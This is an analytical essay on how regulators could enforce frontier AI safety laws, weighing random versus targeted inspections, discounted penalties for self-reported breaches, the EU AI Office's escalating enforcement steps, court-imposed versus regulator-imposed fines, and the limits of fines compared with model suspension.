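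The 11 percent is a serious problem for AI. In Harrington's scheme, firms in good standing cheat because inspectors seldom come, which a regulator might tolerate for minor pollution but not for the security of a frontier model's weights. An AI regulator could reward good standing with less routine paperwork, but still inspect every developer's most dangerous activities frequently. A developer in poor standing might face monthly log checks or resident inspectors, which would be a real burden for most companies.

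Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's result doesn't necessarily hold when the regulator is unsure what compliance costs each firm. An AI regulator will often be unsure, since only the developer knows how much a delay or an extra round of testing would cost.

*Regulatory Dealing* offers a rival explanation for the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some breaches in return for better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator might similarly overlook a late report if the developer strengthened its security. Such a deal could be worthwhile, but private deals would undermine a uniform standard if developers got different terms.

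### What happened when regulators inspected more

Field studies of environmental regulation support the idea that enforcement works. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed the evidence, most of it from the United States, and found that inspections and penalties substantially reduced later violations, both at the plants the regulator had targeted and at others. Emissions also fell significantly, so the improvement wasn't only in paperwork. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* adds that fining one plant often deterred others nearby, and that some plants already within the limits cut their pollution further.

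The same article gives figures for 2011 that help explain why modest fines can work. Fines were only a small part of what companies faced if they were caught. The Environmental Protection Agency fined companies $168 million, but its enforcement actions also required them to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, more than 100 times as much. Courts also sentenced managers to a combined 89 years in prison.

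But more inspections don't always help much. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who also ran the Gujarat auditor experiment, worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. The extra visits were random too, so officials couldn't decide which of these plants got them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that the plants' compliance improved only slightly.

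This is probably because officials already had a rough idea of where to look. When they chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

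This is good evidence for letting inspectors follow their suspicions, but inspectors need information to form them. Duflo and colleagues found that even this regulator had poor information about plants' pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A new AI regulator would have less experience than officials who had been visiting factories for years. An inspector who was friendly with a developer could also easily decide that it never looked suspicious.

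A sensible compromise is to make some inspections random. With ten developers and 20 inspections a year, the regulator could visit each developer once on a random date and use the other ten visits wherever it had most reason to worry. If the random visits found as many serious breaches as the targeted ones, the regulator would know that its criteria for targeting were wrong.

*Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a later survey covering environmental, tax and safety rules, concludes that inspections and sanctions have important effects on behaviour but do not fully explain it, and that regulators need other tools as well.

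### Paying less for a confession

A regulator can also carry out fewer inspections if it makes it worthwhile for developers to report their own breaches. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that a regulator can do this without weakening deterrence by setting the penalty for a self-reported breach equal to, or slightly below, the expected penalty for not reporting it.

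Suppose the fine for an unreported breach is $600 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent, so the expected penalty is $60 million. The regulator charges $59 million if the developer confesses. A developer that would gain $50 million from a breach still has no reason to break the rule. A developer that would gain $70 million breaks it with or without this discount, but with the discount it confesses and pays $59 million. If three of ten developers confess, inspectors only have to check the other seven for that breach.

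The discount in this example is about 90 percent, which the public might find outrageous. A discount of 50 percent might be more acceptable, but it would fail because no company that weighed only money would pay $300 million to avoid an expected penalty of $60 million. Kaplow and Shavell think that real discounts are often too small for this reason. A regulator that caught more breaches could offer a smaller discount. With a detection probability of 50 percent and a fine of $120 million, the expected penalty is still $60 million, but a discount of about 50 percent is enough.

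The discount should also shrink as evidence accumulates, because a late confession saves the regulator little of the investigation.

Even a generous discount won't get offenders to report every breach. Kaplow and Shavell note that some offenders underestimate the risk of getting caught, some know they are unusually hard to catch, and some don't realise they have broken a rule. The last group could be large in AI if developers follow ambiguously worded frameworks. Confessions also save little where officials are already stationed to watch for breaches, so a regulator with resident inspectors at every developer would gain less from them.

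But early confessions can also help to limit harm, which could matter more than the saved inspections. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a toxic spill. If someone has stolen a model's weights, other companies may need to strengthen their defences immediately, so a regulator might reasonably accept a very small payment to hear about the theft that day.

### From dialogue to market withdrawal

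A regulator can escalate penalties instead of choosing a single one. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, proposes starting with persuasion and moving to harsher measures only if a company won't cooperate. In its best-known example, the steps after persuasion are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation.

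In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that persuasion is cheap and that many companies will respond to it, while punishing a cooperative company can make it resentful. But persuasion works much better if the company knows that harsher measures will follow if it doesn't comply. Regulators need penalties between persuasion and closure because a regulator whose only penalty is closing a company down will hardly ever use it, and the company knows this.

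The EU's powers over general-purpose models fit this pattern fairly well. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can request information, then evaluate a model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict its availability.

| Step | What the Commission can do | What might justify going further |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informal dialogue | Ask questions and explain what it expects | The developer delays or gives vague answers |
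| 2. Information request | Demand documents and truthful answers | The answers are inadequate or suggest a systemic risk |
| 3. Evaluation | Test the model, with access to its source code if necessary | Testers find a breach or a serious risk |
| 4. Structured dialogue | Accept the developer's promises to reduce a systemic risk and make them binding | The developer offers too little or breaks its promises |
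| 5. Corrective measures | Require the developer to comply or reduce the risk | The developer doesn't act, or the measures don't work |
| 6. Market measures | Require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | |

The Commission can impose fines for a breach of the Act's duties or for refusing to cooperate during the process, so fines are not a separate step. It can also skip steps, which it would need to do if attackers were already using a model.

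The fourth step is a form of settlement. The developer avoids a long dispute, and the Commission gets a safeguard sooner and can fine the developer if it breaks its promises. But once the Commission makes those promises binding, it can declare that it has no further grounds for action. The public may then never learn whether the developer broke the law, and other developers get no ruling on what the law requires. Publishing the promises and the facts behind them would help with both problems.

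Withdrawal is still a large step up from corrective measures. Hospitals, banks and software companies may depend on a leading model, and withdrawing it overnight would harm them too. The Commission could make the threat more believable by restricting the model in stages, for example by first barring new customers or switching off its ability to act on other computers.

American states have fewer enforcement steps available. California can't suspend a developer's licence because SB 53 doesn't require one. The attorney general can ask a developer to change its conduct, but the threat behind that request under SB 53 is a lawsuit for up to $1 million per violation.

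### Who imposes the penalty

The Commission imposes fines itself, and a developer that objects has to challenge the decision in the EU's courts. In California and New York, the attorney general has to win a civil action before a developer owes anything.

Requiring a lawsuit protects developers from an overzealous regulator, because the official who accuses them doesn't decide the case. But it makes small penalties hardly worth pursuing. If a case would cost the state $3 million for lawyers and expert witnesses, and the most it could win is $1 million, the developer's lawyers will know the state would lose money by suing. An attorney general might still sue to establish what the law means or to embarrass the company, but probably not often.

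A regulator that imposes its own fines can act faster, take on more cases and develop consistent rules about the size of fines. The European Commission investigates companies, accuses them and sets their fines. This is a lot of power for one institution, so the right to appeal matters, but appeals can also cause long delays. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, and an EU court annulled the fine in 2022.

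A mixed system might work better than leaving all penalties to either the regulator or the courts. The regulator could impose modest penalties for clear breaches, such as a missing report, and go to court for the largest ones. It could also have the power to delay a release for a few days while a judge considers the evidence, much as port inspectors can detain tankers.

### Sanctions by December 2026

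No authority appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these safety laws by early December 2026. This isn't surprising, since the Commission's powers were only four months old and the New York and Illinois laws did not yet apply. Uuk reported on 24 November that the Commission was still gathering information about incidents. The open letter to EU leaders urged the Commission to use every available measure, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

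The closest precedent comes from privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The authority also fined OpenAI €15 million, but not until December 2024, more than a year and a half after the order had led to these changes. OpenAI contested the fine.

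### When no fine is large enough

Becker's condition works best when the penalty can exceed the gain, which may not be possible in some frontier AI cases, such as those involving catastrophic harm. Suppose a breach creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer worth $50 billion can be made to pay at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. Kaplow and Shavell's model also caps the fine at what the offender owns.

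Fining the breach itself, whether or not anything goes wrong, partly solves this problem. The regulator doesn't have to wait for a disaster, and a fine far smaller than $1 trillion may be more than enough to make a developer run its tests. But the company still has to be able to pay the fine. A young developer that expects to run out of its investors' money within a year has little to lose from a fine imposed in three years. Personal penalties for executives who knowingly approve a breach may deter such a company better, although they could also discourage people from signing honest but uncertain reports.

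Competition can create the same difficulty for a rich company. Suppose the developer with a $40 billion turnover would lose $2 billion if it delayed a release by two months to finish its safety tests. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, so releasing the model before finishing the tests would be more profitable even if the developer were certain to get caught.

Suspending a model can deter violations better than a fixed fine because the developer loses more when time on the market is worth more. Suppose a developer could release a model two months early by breaking the rules, and each month on the market is worth $1 billion. If the regulator could suspend the model for four months, the developer would do better to wait once the chance of detection passed 50 percent. If release required the regulator's approval, the developer couldn't gain the two months without openly defying the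 law, but the regulator's delays would hold up every developer, including the careful ones.

A mistaken suspension order is also more damaging than a mistaken fine, because a court can't give back the lost months the way it can refund a fine. The developer's rivals would move ahead during the suspension, which makes the threat powerful but gives officials good reason to hesitate. Short orders that expire unless a judge extends them would reduce the damage from an error.

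An order cannot undo every breach. If a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, nobody can withdraw the model from everyone who has it. A suspended developer could also keep using the model internally to build the next one. Customers would notice within minutes if it ignored an order to stop selling the model, but an order to stop training or internal use would be much harder to check.
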